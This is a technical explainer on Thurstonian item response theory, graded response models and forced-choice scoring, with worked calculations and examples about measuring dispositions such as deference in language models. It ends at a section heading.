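# Thurstonian IRT and the multi-unidimensional pairwise preference model for language models' ordered choices

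## How latent-trait models read ordered answers

Thurstonian item response theory and the multi-unidimensional pairwise preference model (MUPP) are statistical models that turn choices between statements into scores on continuous traits, such as agreeableness or deference. Psychologists built both for questionnaires in which people pick the statement that describes them better, instead of rating each one separately. Researchers now also cite both, and occasionally fit them, when comparing language models on dispositions for which no answer is correct. Both build on older ideas about what an ordered answer is.

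Suppose a researcher gives a language model a situation in which a manager asks for help with a plan, but a better plan seems to exist. The model must choose one of five replies: (1) press for the other plan; (2) recommend the other plan but offer help with either; (3) set out both plans without recommending either; (4) help with the manager's plan and mention the other in passing; (5) help with the manager's plan and don't mention the other. The model picks reply 4.

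A researcher can treat that answer as a label. The model chose "4" from five options, much as it might have chosen green from a list of colours, and the researcher can count how often it chooses each one. Alternatively, the researcher can suppose that the five replies mark off five regions of a continuous line, running from little deference to a great deal. A 4 is then a rough measure of the model's position on the line, and it is closer to a 5 than to a 1.

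In the second reading, the position on the line is a latent trait, written θ, which is an unobserved continuous quantity that a researcher infers from a pattern of answers. The question with its five replies is an item. A respondent is whatever gives one full set of answers, which may be a person, a language model, or a language model playing one persona under one instruction. Item response theory (IRT) is the family of models that give the probability of each answer from the respondent's trait and the item's parameters. Most uses of IRT on language models concern ability. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), for example, treats language models as respondents and benchmark questions as items, and records whether each answer was correct. The mathematics also works when no answer is correct, as long as the answers have an order.

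### The graded response model

The standard IRT model for ordered answers is the graded response model, which Samejima presented in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores* (1969). Samejima described it mainly for mental tests but also meant it for attitudes, where a person's agreement may vary continuously in strength even though they express it in a few discrete steps.

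Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, derive the model from a simple account of how a rating comes about, and the account carries over to the manager question. The respondent's trait produces a continuous inclination, aθ + ε. Here a is the item's discrimination, which says how strongly this item responds to the trait, and ε is random noise with a logistic distribution (a bell shape very close to the normal one, with simpler algebra). Four thresholds, κ₁ < κ₂ < κ₃ < κ₄, cut the line into five bands, and the answer is the number of the band in which the inclination falls. An answer of k or higher therefore means that aθ + ε has cleared threshold κₖ₋₁. The probability of that event is the probability that the noise exceeds κₖ₋₁ − aθ, which for logistic noise is

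P(Y ≥ k) = logistic(aθ − κₖ₋₁), for k = 2, …, 5,

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Every answer is at least 1, so P(Y ≥ 1) = 1. The probability of exactly k is the difference between two neighbours, P(Y ≥ k) − P(Y ≥ k + 1).

Suppose a respondent with θ = 0.3 answers an item with a = 1 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The chance of answering 2 or higher is logistic(0.3 + 1.5) = logistic(1.8) = 0.86, so the chance of answering 1 is 0.14. The remaining rows use the same method, and the last column repeats the calculation for a more deferential respondent with θ = 1.3.

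| Answer k | P(Y ≥ k) at θ = 0.3 | P(Y = k) at θ = 0.3 | P(Y = k) at θ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

The distribution at θ = 0.3 is quite flat. One answer to one such item gives little information about the respondent, because a 5 is only about twice as likely from a respondent at θ = 1.3 as from one at θ = 0.3. Several items together give more. Samejima assumes local independence, meaning that answers to different items are independent once θ is known, so their probabilities multiply. Ten items like this one, all answered 5, are then more than 700 times as likely from the respondent at 1.3 as from the one at 0.3.

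The discrimination a governs how fast this happens. If a were 0, every respondent would have the same probabilities of giving the five answers (0.18, 0.20, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.18), so the item would not measure the trait. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, use the same formula for language models' seven-point ratings, with a negative a when agreeing with a statement indicates less of the trait. Choi and colleagues and Samejima write the bracket as a(θ − b) instead of aθ − κ. The model is the same, with b = κ/a, but b is a position on the trait's scale and κ is not, so thresholds from two papers cannot be compared without checking which form each uses.

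The scale has no natural zero or unit. We can rescale or shift θ, adjust a and the κs to match, and get the same probabilities for every answer. Choi and colleagues fix the scale in the usual way, by giving θ a standard normal distribution. A score of 0.3 then means 0.3 standard deviations above the average of an assumed population of respondents, not "slightly deferential" in any absolute sense. Samejima adds that, without some outside criterion, we can learn from the data that A ranks above B and B above C, but not whether the first gap is larger than the second, because a different choice of curve would space the respondents differently.

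The ordering of the categories is a hypothesis, and data can count against it. Samejima tested 883 junior high school students in the suburbs of Tokyo on items that included two puzzles in which letters stood for digits. For each puzzle, Samejima sorted the students into three grades: those who solved it, those who found the first correspondences and got stuck, and the rest. Samejima then used the model to predict how the students in each grade would score on twelve other items. The predictions were close for the first puzzle but far off for the middle grade of the second, where the chi-squared misfit was about 252, compared with about 10 for the middle grade of the first. Samejima suggested that the reasoning in the second puzzle was less uniform, so getting halfway did not reflect half as much of the same ability. Something similar could happen with the manager question if setting out both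 plans evenly came from a habit of thoroughness and had little to do with deference.

Graded response models also assume that having more of the trait always makes higher answers more likely. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) treats this as a known shortcoming of these models when there is a single trait. For example, a respondent who never defers to a manager will disagree with the statement "I sometimes defer to a manager", and so may one who always does.

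### What the label reading discards

Tutz (2019), in *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?*, gives a test for whether a model uses the order of the categories. A model is nominal if it still holds after any reshuffling of the category numbers, and ordinal if, for every cut point, a higher trait value makes an answer above the cut more likely. Tutz also considers a stricter requirement, that for any two categories the odds of the higher against the lower should rise with the trait, and proves that the logistic graded response model meets it. In the table above, for example, the odds of a 5 against a 4 rise from about 1.1 at θ = 0.3 to about 1.9 at θ = 1.3.

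Treating answers as unordered labels discards this structure and most of what lets a researcher combine answers. A 5 then differs from a 4 as much as it does from a 1, and a 4 on the manager question has no bearing on a 4 on another question about deference. If ten language models each answer 20 five-option questions once, a researcher who treats answers this way has to estimate four probabilities for each model on each question, or 800 in all, from 200 answers. The graded response model has ten traits and 100 item parameters, and every answer a language model gives helps estimate its one trait.

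The psychologist R. Darrell Bock's nominal response model still uses a latent trait but, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it treats the options as unordered and gives each one its own parameters. This is useful in a multiple-choice test, where which wrong answer a student picks may be informative. However, the model needs more parameters per item. For five options it has eight free parameters, while the graded model has five.

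Some evidence on how ignoring order affects accuracy comes from language models used as judges, which grade texts on a rating scale. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, fits a graded response model in which θ is the quality of a text and each judge is treated as an item, with its own discrimination and thresholds. The main alternative, the Dawid–Skene model, ignores order and gives each judge a full table of how often a text of each true grade receives each rating. On a five-point scale, that table has 25 cells, while the graded model needs five parameters per judge. With 1,600 news summaries, the two models perform about equally well, and their scores correlate with human ratings at 0.556 and 0.555. With only 50 summaries, the correlation falls to 0.550 for the graded model and 0.529 for Dawid–Skene. On 50 dialogue responses, the correlations are 0.696 and 0.678, respectively.

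These gaps are modest, and order is not their only cause. Ahn's method also shrinks the influence of uninformative judges, and two other methods that ignore order but use fewer parameters than Dawid–Skene score closer to it, within 0.007 on the summaries and 0.016 on the dialogues. Order seems to help most when a researcher has few answers and the alternative is a model with many free parameters, as in studies that give a handful of language models a short questionnaire.

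The opposite mistake is to read too much into the numbers. Averaging the codes 1 to 5 assumes that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. *SIGMA* (2026), a system that estimates the severity of depression from clinical interviews, predicts answers on a scale of "not at all", "several days", "more than half the days" and "nearly every day", where the steps may not be equal. It therefore uses a graded response model, which learns the boundaries between answers from the data. Assuming equal spacing is sometimes harmless, but this has to be checked. *BeliefScope* (2026), a study of how language models revise their answers under evidence and under pressure, recoded a five-category response in 5,000 ways that preserved the order and varied the gaps. Its main contrast stayed positive in all of them, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

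The same idea appears in AI safety testing. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) examines audits in which one language model probes another for bad behaviour. It assumes that the audited model has a latent, real-valued propensity for each behaviour, and treats the judges' scores as a discretised version of that propensity.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The graded response model describes a respondent who rates one thing at a time. Models of choices between two things usually start from work more than forty years older. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis L. Thurstone asked how to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting, using only judgments that one specimen is better than another.

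Thurstone observed that a person who compares the same two options on different days may judge them differently. He inferred that the impression an option makes fluctuates, and described it by a normal distribution on a psychological scale. For a single observer, the distribution is normal by definition rather than by assumption, because Thurstone defined the scale's spacing to make it so. In later choice models, an option's utility is the strength of its appeal at the moment of choice, and the person chooses the option with the larger utility.

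Let i and k now stand for two options. Their utilities have means μᵢ and μₖ, standard deviations σᵢ and σₖ, and correlation ρ. The respondent picks i whenever the difference between the two utilities is positive. That difference is itself normal, with mean μᵢ − μₖ and variance σᵢ² + σₖ² − 2ρσᵢσₖ. The probability that it exceeds zero is therefore

P(i over k) = Φ((μᵢ − μₖ) / √(σᵢ² + σₖ² − 2ρσᵢσₖ)),

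where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Thurstone wrote the law the other way round, since the proportion of judgments is what one observes and the distance on the scale is what one wants.

Thurstone saw two ways that the utilities of two options could be correlated. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast makes it negative, because a very fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. Suppose the two utilities have standard deviations of 1, means half a unit apart, and correlation ρ. The better option is chosen 64 percent of the time when ρ = 0. This rises to 69 percent when ρ = 0.5, because shared fluctuations cancel in the difference, and falls to 61 percent when ρ = −0.5.

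If every pair of options had its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than observed proportions, and the problem would have no solution. Thurstone therefore listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. With a single correlation for all pairs, a researcher needs at least five options, which give ten proportions for nine unknowns. The simplest and most used is Case V, which sets the correlation to zero and makes all the standard deviations equal. With that common standard deviation as the unit, the law becomes

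P(i over k) = Φ((μᵢ − μₖ) / √2),

so that two options one unit apart produce a 76 to 24 split. Thurstone recommended Case V for rather coarse scaling and warned against assuming equal dispersions without a test.

The law's assumptions also depend on whether judgments vary within one observer or across a group. The law originally described one observer who judges each pair many times. Thurstone extended it to a group in which each member judges each pair once, and applied Case V this way in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. For a group, however, normality is an assumption that could be false, and Thurstone thought it safe only if the group does not divide into camps with prejudices for or against particular features. A collection of language models from a few developers might well divide like that. There is also the separate question of what varies at all when a model gives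 the same answer every time.

Replacing the normal curve in Thurstone's law with the logistic one gives the Bradley–Terry model, P(i over k) = logistic(μᵢ − μₖ). *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) writes both models as F(μᵢ − μₖ), with a different curve for F. Its running example is a survey of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six European universities in pairs as places to spend a semester abroad. The Thurstone model puts London at 0.982 and Paris at 0.561, with Stockholm fixed at zero and the standard deviation of the difference as the unit (which absorbs the √2). The predicted probability that a student prefers London to Paris is therefore Φ(0.421), or 0.66. In the raw data, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the undecided students evenly gives London 66 percent, so the model fits this pair well.

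Stockholm's value is set to zero arbitrarily, because comparisons reveal only the differences between options. As Cattelan points out, two people can make identical choices even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. This is the main drawback of asking for choices instead of ratings. Thurstone's law also doesn't measure the students, since the μs only place the universities on a scale. To score respondents, a model has to let each option's utility depend on the respondent's traits, as Thurstonian IRT does according to *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (2026).

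### Four formats that share a name

Papers on language models use "ordinal" and "forced choice" for several kinds of question, and the kinds call for different models.

| Format | What the respondent does | What the order is an order of |
|---|---|---|
| Pick between two statements | names the one that fits better | two utilities |
| Ranking | arranges three or more statements by fit | several utilities |
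| Graded preference | says which of two statements fits better, and by how much | sizes of the difference between two utilities |
| Pick among options placed in advance | chooses one of several replies to which a researcher has already given scale positions | positions on one trait |

Thurstone's law applies directly to a single pick between two statements. A ranking can be broken down into such picks, one for each pair, but they are not independent. Three statements make three pairs, and three separate picks could come out in eight ways. A ranking allows only six of these, because someone who puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C.

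A graded preference combines the two ideas in this section by using thresholds to divide the difference between two utilities into ordered categories. Okada and colleagues show a language model two statements side by side and ask for a number from 1, meaning that the left one is much more accurate, to 7, meaning that the right one is. Unlike a 7 on an ordinary rating scale, a 7 here can be given even if the right-hand statement describes the respondent poorly, as long as the left-hand one is much less accurate. The Vienna survey, which includes "no preference" answers, uses the same format with three categories. When Cattelan places "no preference" between two thresholds, the model predicts 61 percent for London, 28 percent for Paris and 11 percent for no preference.

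The manager question belongs to the last row of the table. All five replies concern the same trait, and whoever wrote the scoring key decided their order. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, uses this format to compare developers' models. Each item is a short passage with a blank and five ways to fill it, which a rubric places at levels 1 to 5. Bosnjakovic shuffles the five options, so the tested model is not shown the scale, and acknowledges not having established that the options form a monotonic scale.

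Two different models could describe such answers. The graded response model assumes a single inclination, and the reply depends on which thresholds that inclination falls between. A Thurstonian model assumes five utilities, one for each reply, and the language model chooses the reply with the largest. Bock's nominal model is a logistic version of the second, in which each reply's utility rises or falls with θ at its own rate. Tutz shows that Bock's model becomes ordinal exactly when those rates increase in the order of the categories. A researcher can therefore test the scoring key by fitting the model without imposing an order and checking whether the estimated rates follow the rubric's order. If utility increased faster with deference for reply 3 than for reply 4, the key would be wrong for that item, and averaging its codes would mix up more and less deferential language models.

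## Thurstonian IRT for choices between statements

Many forced-choice questionnaires group statements about different traits into blocks of two or more, and respondents choose from or rank the statements in each block. A respondent can agree with every flattering statement on a rating scale, but cannot rank them all first. The traditional scoring method produces scores that cannot be compared between respondents. Thurstonian IRT tries to recover comparable scores from the same answers by modelling how respondents chose.

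### Why adding up ranks fails

The traditional method awards points by rank. In a block of three, the statement the respondent puts first adds 2 points to the score for the trait it measures, the next adds 1 and the last adds 0. Suppose respondent X ranks the statements below in the order A, B, C, and respondent Y ranks them in the order C, A, B.

| Statement | Trait | Points for X | Points for Y |
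|---|---|---|---|
| A. I go along with what the person in charge wants | deference | 2 | 1 |
| B. I check my work for mistakes | conscientiousness | 1 | 0 |
| C. I look for the good in people | agreeableness | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 3 | 3 |

Any other ranking would also total 3, so every respondent has 30 points after ten such blocks. Because this total is fixed, such scores are ipsative, meaning they compare traits within one respondent. Brown (2016), in *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, describes them as scaled in relation to the person's own mean.

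X has more deference points than Y but may well be less deferential. Suppose X's true levels of deference, conscientiousness and agreeableness are −1.0, −1.5 and −2.0, in standard deviations from the average, while Y's are 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5. If the statements are otherwise equally appealing and there is no noise, X and Y give the rankings in the table. Y is two standard deviations more deferential than X but gets fewer deference points. Brown points out in the doctoral thesis *How Item Response Theory can solve problems of ipsative data* that two people whose traits come in the same order will ideally get identical profiles, even if one is high on everything and the other is low.

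The fixed total also distorts correlations. A constant has no variance, so the variances and covariances of the scores must sum to zero. With k traits there are k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, so if the variances are equal, the average correlation between traits is −1/(k − 1). That is −1 for two traits, −0.33 for four and −0.03 for thirty. A researcher who scored language models this way on only deference and agreeableness would find a perfect negative correlation, even if the more deferential models were also more agreeable.

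Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012) explain in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* that the covariances with any outside measure must also sum to zero. If one trait truly predicts better job performance, at least one other trait must appear to predict worse performance. Standard reliability statistics fail as well, because a statement's points depend on the other statements in its block. A perfectly consistent respondent can give 2 points to a measure of deference in one block and 0 to an equally good measure of it in another.

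### From rankings to a probability

Adding up ranks treats "more than the other statements here" as "a lot". Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, model the choice itself instead of adding up points.

Thurstonian IRT first splits each ranking of n statements into its n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a block of four gives six pairs. Each pair gives a binary outcome, which is 1 if the respondent prefers the first statement and 0 otherwise. X's ranking (A, B, C) becomes 1, 1, 1 for the pairs {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, and Y's ranking (C, A, B) becomes 1, 0, 0.

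Some questionnaires ask only which statement is most like the respondent and which is least. In a block of three, this gives the whole ranking, but in a block of four, it doesn't give the order of the two middle statements. The respondent's other choices determine which comparison is missing, so the gap is not random. In *Fitting a Thurstonian IRT model to forced-choice data using Mplus*, a tutorial for a statistics program, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012) show with 2,000 simulated respondents that ignoring the gap makes the estimated loadings too high. They correct this with multiple imputation, in which they fill in the missing outcomes many times, fit the model to each completed data set and average the estimates.

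The next step is to say where a statement's appeal comes from. In Case V of Thurstone's law, the utilities of different options are independent. That is implausible for statements that measure the same trait or related ones, so Brown and Maydeu-Olivares let each utility depend on a trait:

tᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢθa + εᵢ.

Here tᵢ is the utility of statement i, which for a self-description is roughly how well the statement seems to fit. Its mean over all respondents is μᵢ. The respondent's level on trait a, which the statement measures, is θa. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the utility depends on that trait. It is positive if agreement indicates more of the trait (the statement is then called positively keyed) and negative if agreement indicates less. The unique error εᵢ covers everything else about this respondent's reaction to this statement, and is normal with mean 0 and variance ψᵢ². The traits are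 also normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and may correlate.

Like the graded response model, Thurstonian IRT is a dominance model, in which a higher trait level always makes a positively keyed statement more appealing. It doesn't suit a statement such as "My attention to detail is about average", which best fits people in the middle. Such statements need an ideal-point model, in which respondents are most likely to endorse a statement when their trait level is close to the statement's position.

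Now let statement k measure another trait, b. Subtracting one utility from the other gives

tᵢ − tₖ = −γ + λᵢθa − λₖθb + εᵢ − εₖ.

The threshold γ equals −(μᵢ − μₖ), so −γ is the head start that statement i has over statement k for a respondent who is average on both traits. For a given respondent, only the two errors are random. They are independent, with variances ψᵢ² and ψₖ², so Thurstone's law gives

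P(i over k) = Φ((−γ + λᵢθa − λₖθb) / √(ψᵢ² + ψₖ²)),

so that an option's mean utility, which was the same for everyone in the original law, now moves with the respondent's trait.

The equation has no separate error term for the comparison itself. This is reasonable within a ranking, because the choices it implies are always consistent with each other. If a questionnaire repeats statements across separate pairs, a respondent can choose inconsistently, and the model then needs an extra error term.

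### One pair worked through

Dividing the threshold and both loadings by the square root simplifies the equation, leaving a standardized intercept and two slopes. If the intercept is 0.1 and the slopes are 0.8 for statement i and 0.6 for statement k, then P(i over k) = Φ(0.1 + 0.8θa − 0.6θb).

| θa | θb | 0.1 + 0.8θa − 0.6θb | P(i over k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.42 |
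| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 |

The respondent in the first row is high on trait a and low on trait b, and nearly always picks statement i. The respondent in the last row is one standard deviation higher on both traits than the one in the middle row, but the probability of picking statement i rises only from 0.42 to 0.50. A pair of positively keyed statements therefore provides information about the difference between two traits but almost none about their sum.

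If statement k is reverse-keyed, its slope becomes −0.6, the minus signs cancel, and the probability is Φ(0.1 + 0.8θa + 0.6θb). The same two respondents now choose statement i with probabilities 0.66 and 0.96. A questionnaire with both kinds of pair provides information about the difference and the sum, so a researcher can estimate each trait separately.

Two statements about the same trait make a poor pair if their loadings are similar, because the trait terms in the equation reduce to (λᵢ − λₖ)θa. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, two excellent measures of the trait produce a comparison with a loading of only 0.1. Brown, in *Personality Assessment, Forced-Choice*, gives the example of two statements about having one's paperwork in order. Tidy people agree with both statements and untidy people agree with neither, so everyone chooses more or less at random. Brown argues that this is a property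 of comparative judgments in general, so a different model would not fix it.

### Constraints and correlated errors

Like the graded response model, this model needs some constraints to be identified, meaning that the data determine a single set of parameter values. Researchers fix the unit of the traits by giving each trait a variance of 1. They must also fix the unit of the errors, because doubling every utility in a block leaves all the choices unchanged. How they do this depends on the block size.

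In a questionnaire made of pairs, each statement appears in only one comparison. Its unique variance enters the model only through the sum ψᵢ² + ψₖ², so the data cannot determine how the sum divides between the two statements. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares set both variances to 0.5. This makes the sum 1, so the square root drops out of the equation and the loadings are the slopes.

In blocks of three or more, a researcher needs to fix only one statement's unique variance at 1 in each block. The others can be estimated from the data because the errors of different comparisons correlate. If something other than deference makes statement A unusually appealing to a respondent, A is more likely to beat both B and C. When all unique variances are equal, the errors of {A, B} and {A, C} correlate at 0.5. The errors of {A, B} and {B, C} correlate at −0.5, because B comes second in one pair and first in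 the other. Unequal unique variances produce a different pattern of correlations, which a researcher can use to estimate their relative sizes. In a block of four, the errors of {A, B} and {C, D} are uncorrelated because the pairs share no statement.

Each statement also keeps the same loading in all its comparisons. Nine statements in three blocks of three produce nine comparisons with two loadings each, but only nine of those 18 loadings are distinct. Strictly, the threshold for A over C should equal the threshold for A over B plus the threshold for B over C. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares instead estimate a separate threshold γ for every pair, because the mean utilities don't matter when the aim is to score respondents.

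The model needs further constraints in two situations. The first is when pairs measure exactly two traits. Every comparison then depends on both traits, and the researcher has to fix the two loadings of one pair as well. The second is when the loadings within each block are equal, or too similar for the data to distinguish. Each comparison then depends only on a difference, λ(θa − θb), so five traits give only four independent differences. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares warn in their tutorial that the software may not report this problem. Its signs are loadings near zero for one trait, large standard errors for that trait's correlations with the others, and implausibly high correlations. They suggest constraining the loadings in each block to be equal and setting one trait correlation to a value expected from theory. The model can then be estimated, but that correlation is an assumption.

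### Estimating the parameters and scoring respondents

Calibration means estimating the parameters of the statements, before or together with the respondents' scores. The usual method for IRT models, full maximum likelihood, is impractical here because the errors are correlated and there are many traits. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares use a two-stage method instead.

In the first stage, the software estimates a tetrachoric correlation for every pair of binary outcomes, which is the correlation that two underlying normal variables would need to produce the observed table of zeros and ones. It also estimates a threshold for each outcome from the proportion of respondents who preferred the first statement. In the second stage, the software uses least squares to find the loadings, unique variances and trait correlations that come closest to reproducing these correlations and thresholds. The remaining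 discrepancy gives a test of fit. For blocks of three or more statements, the researcher has to correct the degrees of freedom by hand, because the correlations and thresholds contain one redundancy for each block of three and four for each block of four.

Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019), in *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, offer a Bayesian alternative that uses Stan, a program for sampling from probability distributions. They add a random effect for each combination of respondent and statement, and include it in every comparison that involves the statement. These effects account for the error that comparisons in a block share, so the comparisons are independent once the effects are known. The method gives a full distribution for every parameter instead of a single estimate.

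Bürkner and colleagues compared Stan with Mplus, the program used in the 2011 paper, and lavaan, a free package that also uses structural equation modelling. When blocks mixed positively and negatively keyed statements, Mplus and Stan recovered the traits equally well and lavaan slightly less well. But with five traits, mixed keying and 27 blocks for each trait, Mplus reached a solution in only 28 to 38 percent of simulated data sets, often because it estimated a negative variance. Stan avoids this problem by ruling out impossible values, but it is much slower, and some runs took days.

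Once the statements have parameters, the researcher can score each respondent. The usual score is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable set of traits given the respondent's choices and the distribution of traits in the population. The software looks for the traits that maximise

−½ θᵀR⁻¹θ + Σ [y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)],

where θ is the list of the respondent's traits, R is the matrix of correlations between traits, y is a binary outcome and P is the model's probability that y = 1. The sum runs over all the respondent's comparisons. It grows as the traits explain the choices better, while the first term penalises traits far from the average. Adding up the comparisons like this treats them as independent, which is false within blocks of three or more. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares accept the simplification for scoring, but not for calibration, because it makes little difference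 to the scores.

The first term pulls every score toward the population mean. Suppose a respondent always picks the statement about trait a over statements about a trait on which we know the respondent to be average. The choices alone would support an infinitely high score, since a higher θa always makes them more probable. If every intercept is 0 and every slope for trait a is 0.8, the MAP score is about 1.1 after four such choices, 1.7 after 12 and 2.1 after 24. A short questionnaire therefore makes respondents look more alike than they are. Bürkner and colleagues found the same compression in all three programs, with low traits estimated too high and high traits too low. Extreme scores also had larger standard errors than average ones.

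### Simulations with known traits

In a simulation, researchers can compare estimated traits with the true ones, which are unknown for real respondents. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares first simulated questionnaires that measured two traits with pairs of statements. They varied the number of pairs (12 or 24), the correlation between the traits (−0.5, 0 or 0.5) and the keying. In half of the conditions, every statement was positively keyed. In the rest, half of the pairs combined a positively keyed statement with a negatively keyed one. Loadings ranged from 0.65 to 0.95, which is high for a personality questionnaire. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 respondents for each of the 12 conditions.

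The table shows reliability, meaning the squared correlation between true and estimated scores, averaged over the two traits. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares computed it from only the first data set in each condition, so small differences mean little.

| Keying | Pairs | Traits correlate at −0.5 | Uncorrelated | Traits correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 12 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| All positive | 24 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
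| Mixed | 12 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Mixed | 24 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Keying matters far more than questionnaire length. Doubling a questionnaire that has only positively keyed statements barely helps, because the extra pairs add information about the difference between the traits but almost none about their sum. Calibration was also poor with 12 positively keyed pairs, as between 13 and 19 percent of the data sets gave no solution and the estimated standard errors were on average roughly eight to fourteen times too large.

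The effect of the trait correlation follows from the model. The information a pair provides about trait a is proportional to (βᵢ − βₖr)², where βᵢ and βₖ are the two slopes and r is the correlation between the traits. With the slopes from the worked example, 0.8 and 0.6, this factor is 1.21 when r = −0.5, 0.64 when r = 0 and 0.25 when r = 0.5. If statement k is negatively keyed, βₖ changes sign and a positive correlation increases the information. A questionnaire on deference and agreeableness, which one might expect to rise together, would be in the worst cell of the table if it used only positively keyed pairs.

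The second set of simulations used five traits with correlations taken from the manual of an established personality inventory. The same 60 statements, 12 for each trait, appeared in blocks of two, three or four, and simulated respondents ranked all the statements in each block.

| Statements per block | Blocks | Binary outcomes | Mean reliability, all positive | Mean reliability, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
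| 2 | 30 | 30 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 15 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Larger blocks get more comparisons out of the same statements but make the task harder for the respondent. As blocks grow, reliability keeps rising with mixed keying but stops at 0.75 with positive keying, even though blocks of four yield 50% more comparisons than blocks of three. Even reaching 0.75 depends on a favourable choice of traits, since the positive and negative correlations between the five averaged about zero. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares note that reversing one trait, by measuring emotional stability instead of neuroticism, would make the average correlation positive and noticeably worsen the result. Bürkner and colleagues later disputed whether uniformly keyed blocks can measure so few traits accurately enough to compare people.

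A researcher with real data does not know the true traits and has to estimate reliability from the model. In the mixed designs with blocks of three and four, those estimates were 2 to 3 percentage points too high. In the positively keyed designs, they averaged 0.87 for blocks of three and 0.91 for blocks of four, when the true figure was about 0.75. A high estimate is thus weak evidence that a uniformly keyed questionnaire works. The test of fit rejected a correct model about 27 percent of the time with blocks of three and 37 percent with blocks of four, when it should have done so 5 percent of the time.

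### Questionnaires answered by people

The customer-service study by Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tests whether the model removes the fixed total in practice. It used a commercial questionnaire for sales and service staff that measures 16 traits with 128 positively keyed statements in blocks of four. In each block, 610 people rated every statement on a five-point scale, then picked the one most like them and the one least like them. Each person therefore had ratings, traditional rank points and Thurstonian IRT scores.

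Brown and Maydeu-Olivares standardized all the scores and averaged each person's 16 traits. With rank points, these averages ran only from −0.13 to 0.12, so nobody could score high or low overall. The averages ran from −1.22 to 1.03 with Thurstonian IRT and from −1.56 to 1.44 with ratings. The average correlation between traits was −0.07 for rank points, which is the value of −1/(k − 1) for k = 16 traits. It was 0.12 for Thurstonian IRT scores and 0.22 for ratings.

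The scoring method also affected what the traits seemed to predict. Among 219 call-centre operators, rank points for flexibility and persuasiveness correlated negatively with the operators' bonuses. With Thurstonian IRT, all five statistically significant correlations were positive, as with the ratings.

The order of people on each trait changed less. The median correlation between forced-choice scores and ratings was 0.68 for rank points and 0.70 for Thurstonian IRT. With 16 traits, the model therefore mainly corrected the overall level of each profile. Rank points distort more when there are fewer traits, so the benefit could be larger in a short questionnaire if its design allows the model to recover the levels. Brown had developed the model while working for SHL, which publishes this questionnaire, and had a practical interest in fixing the format's problems.

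In a smaller application in the 2011 paper, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares followed their own design advice to build a questionnaire on the Big Five, the broad personality traits of neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. It had 60 statements in 20 blocks of three, with eight positively and four negatively keyed statements for each trait. The respondents were 438 volunteers in the United Kingdom. In each block, they first rated the three statements and then chose the ones that fit them most and least.

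Brown and Maydeu-Olivares fitted the Thurstonian model to the choices and the graded response model to the ratings. The Thurstonian model fitted better, with a root mean square error of approximation (a measure of misfit for which lower is better) of 0.025 against 0.051. The two analyses gave similar correlations between traits, except that agreeableness and openness correlated at 0.41 in the ratings but at 0.15 in the choices. They suggest that some volunteers inflated their ratings on both traits to make a good impression. That is plausible, but the study had no independent measure of socially desirable responding.

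Scores from the two formats correlated at between 0.69 for agreeableness and 0.82 for extraversion, about as high as their reliabilities allow. For example, the reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.78 for agreeableness limit the correlation to about √(0.60 × 0.78) = 0.68. The procedure may partly explain the agreement, since the volunteers chose between statements they had rated moments earlier.

The reliability of the forced-choice scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.77, well below the 0.86 in the simulation with the same design, mainly because the real statements were weaker measures of their traits, with most loadings between 0.5 and 0.7. Ratings of the same statements by the same people were more reliable, at 0.78 to 0.84. Unlike a binary choice between two statements, a five-point rating records how strongly each statement applies.

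## Thurstonian IRT for graded preferences

Two respondents may pick the same statement even if one finds it slightly more accurate than its partner and the other finds it far more accurate. Graded preferences record this difference, and Thurstonian IRT models them by replacing the single threshold between "left" and "right" with several.

### From one cut to six thresholds

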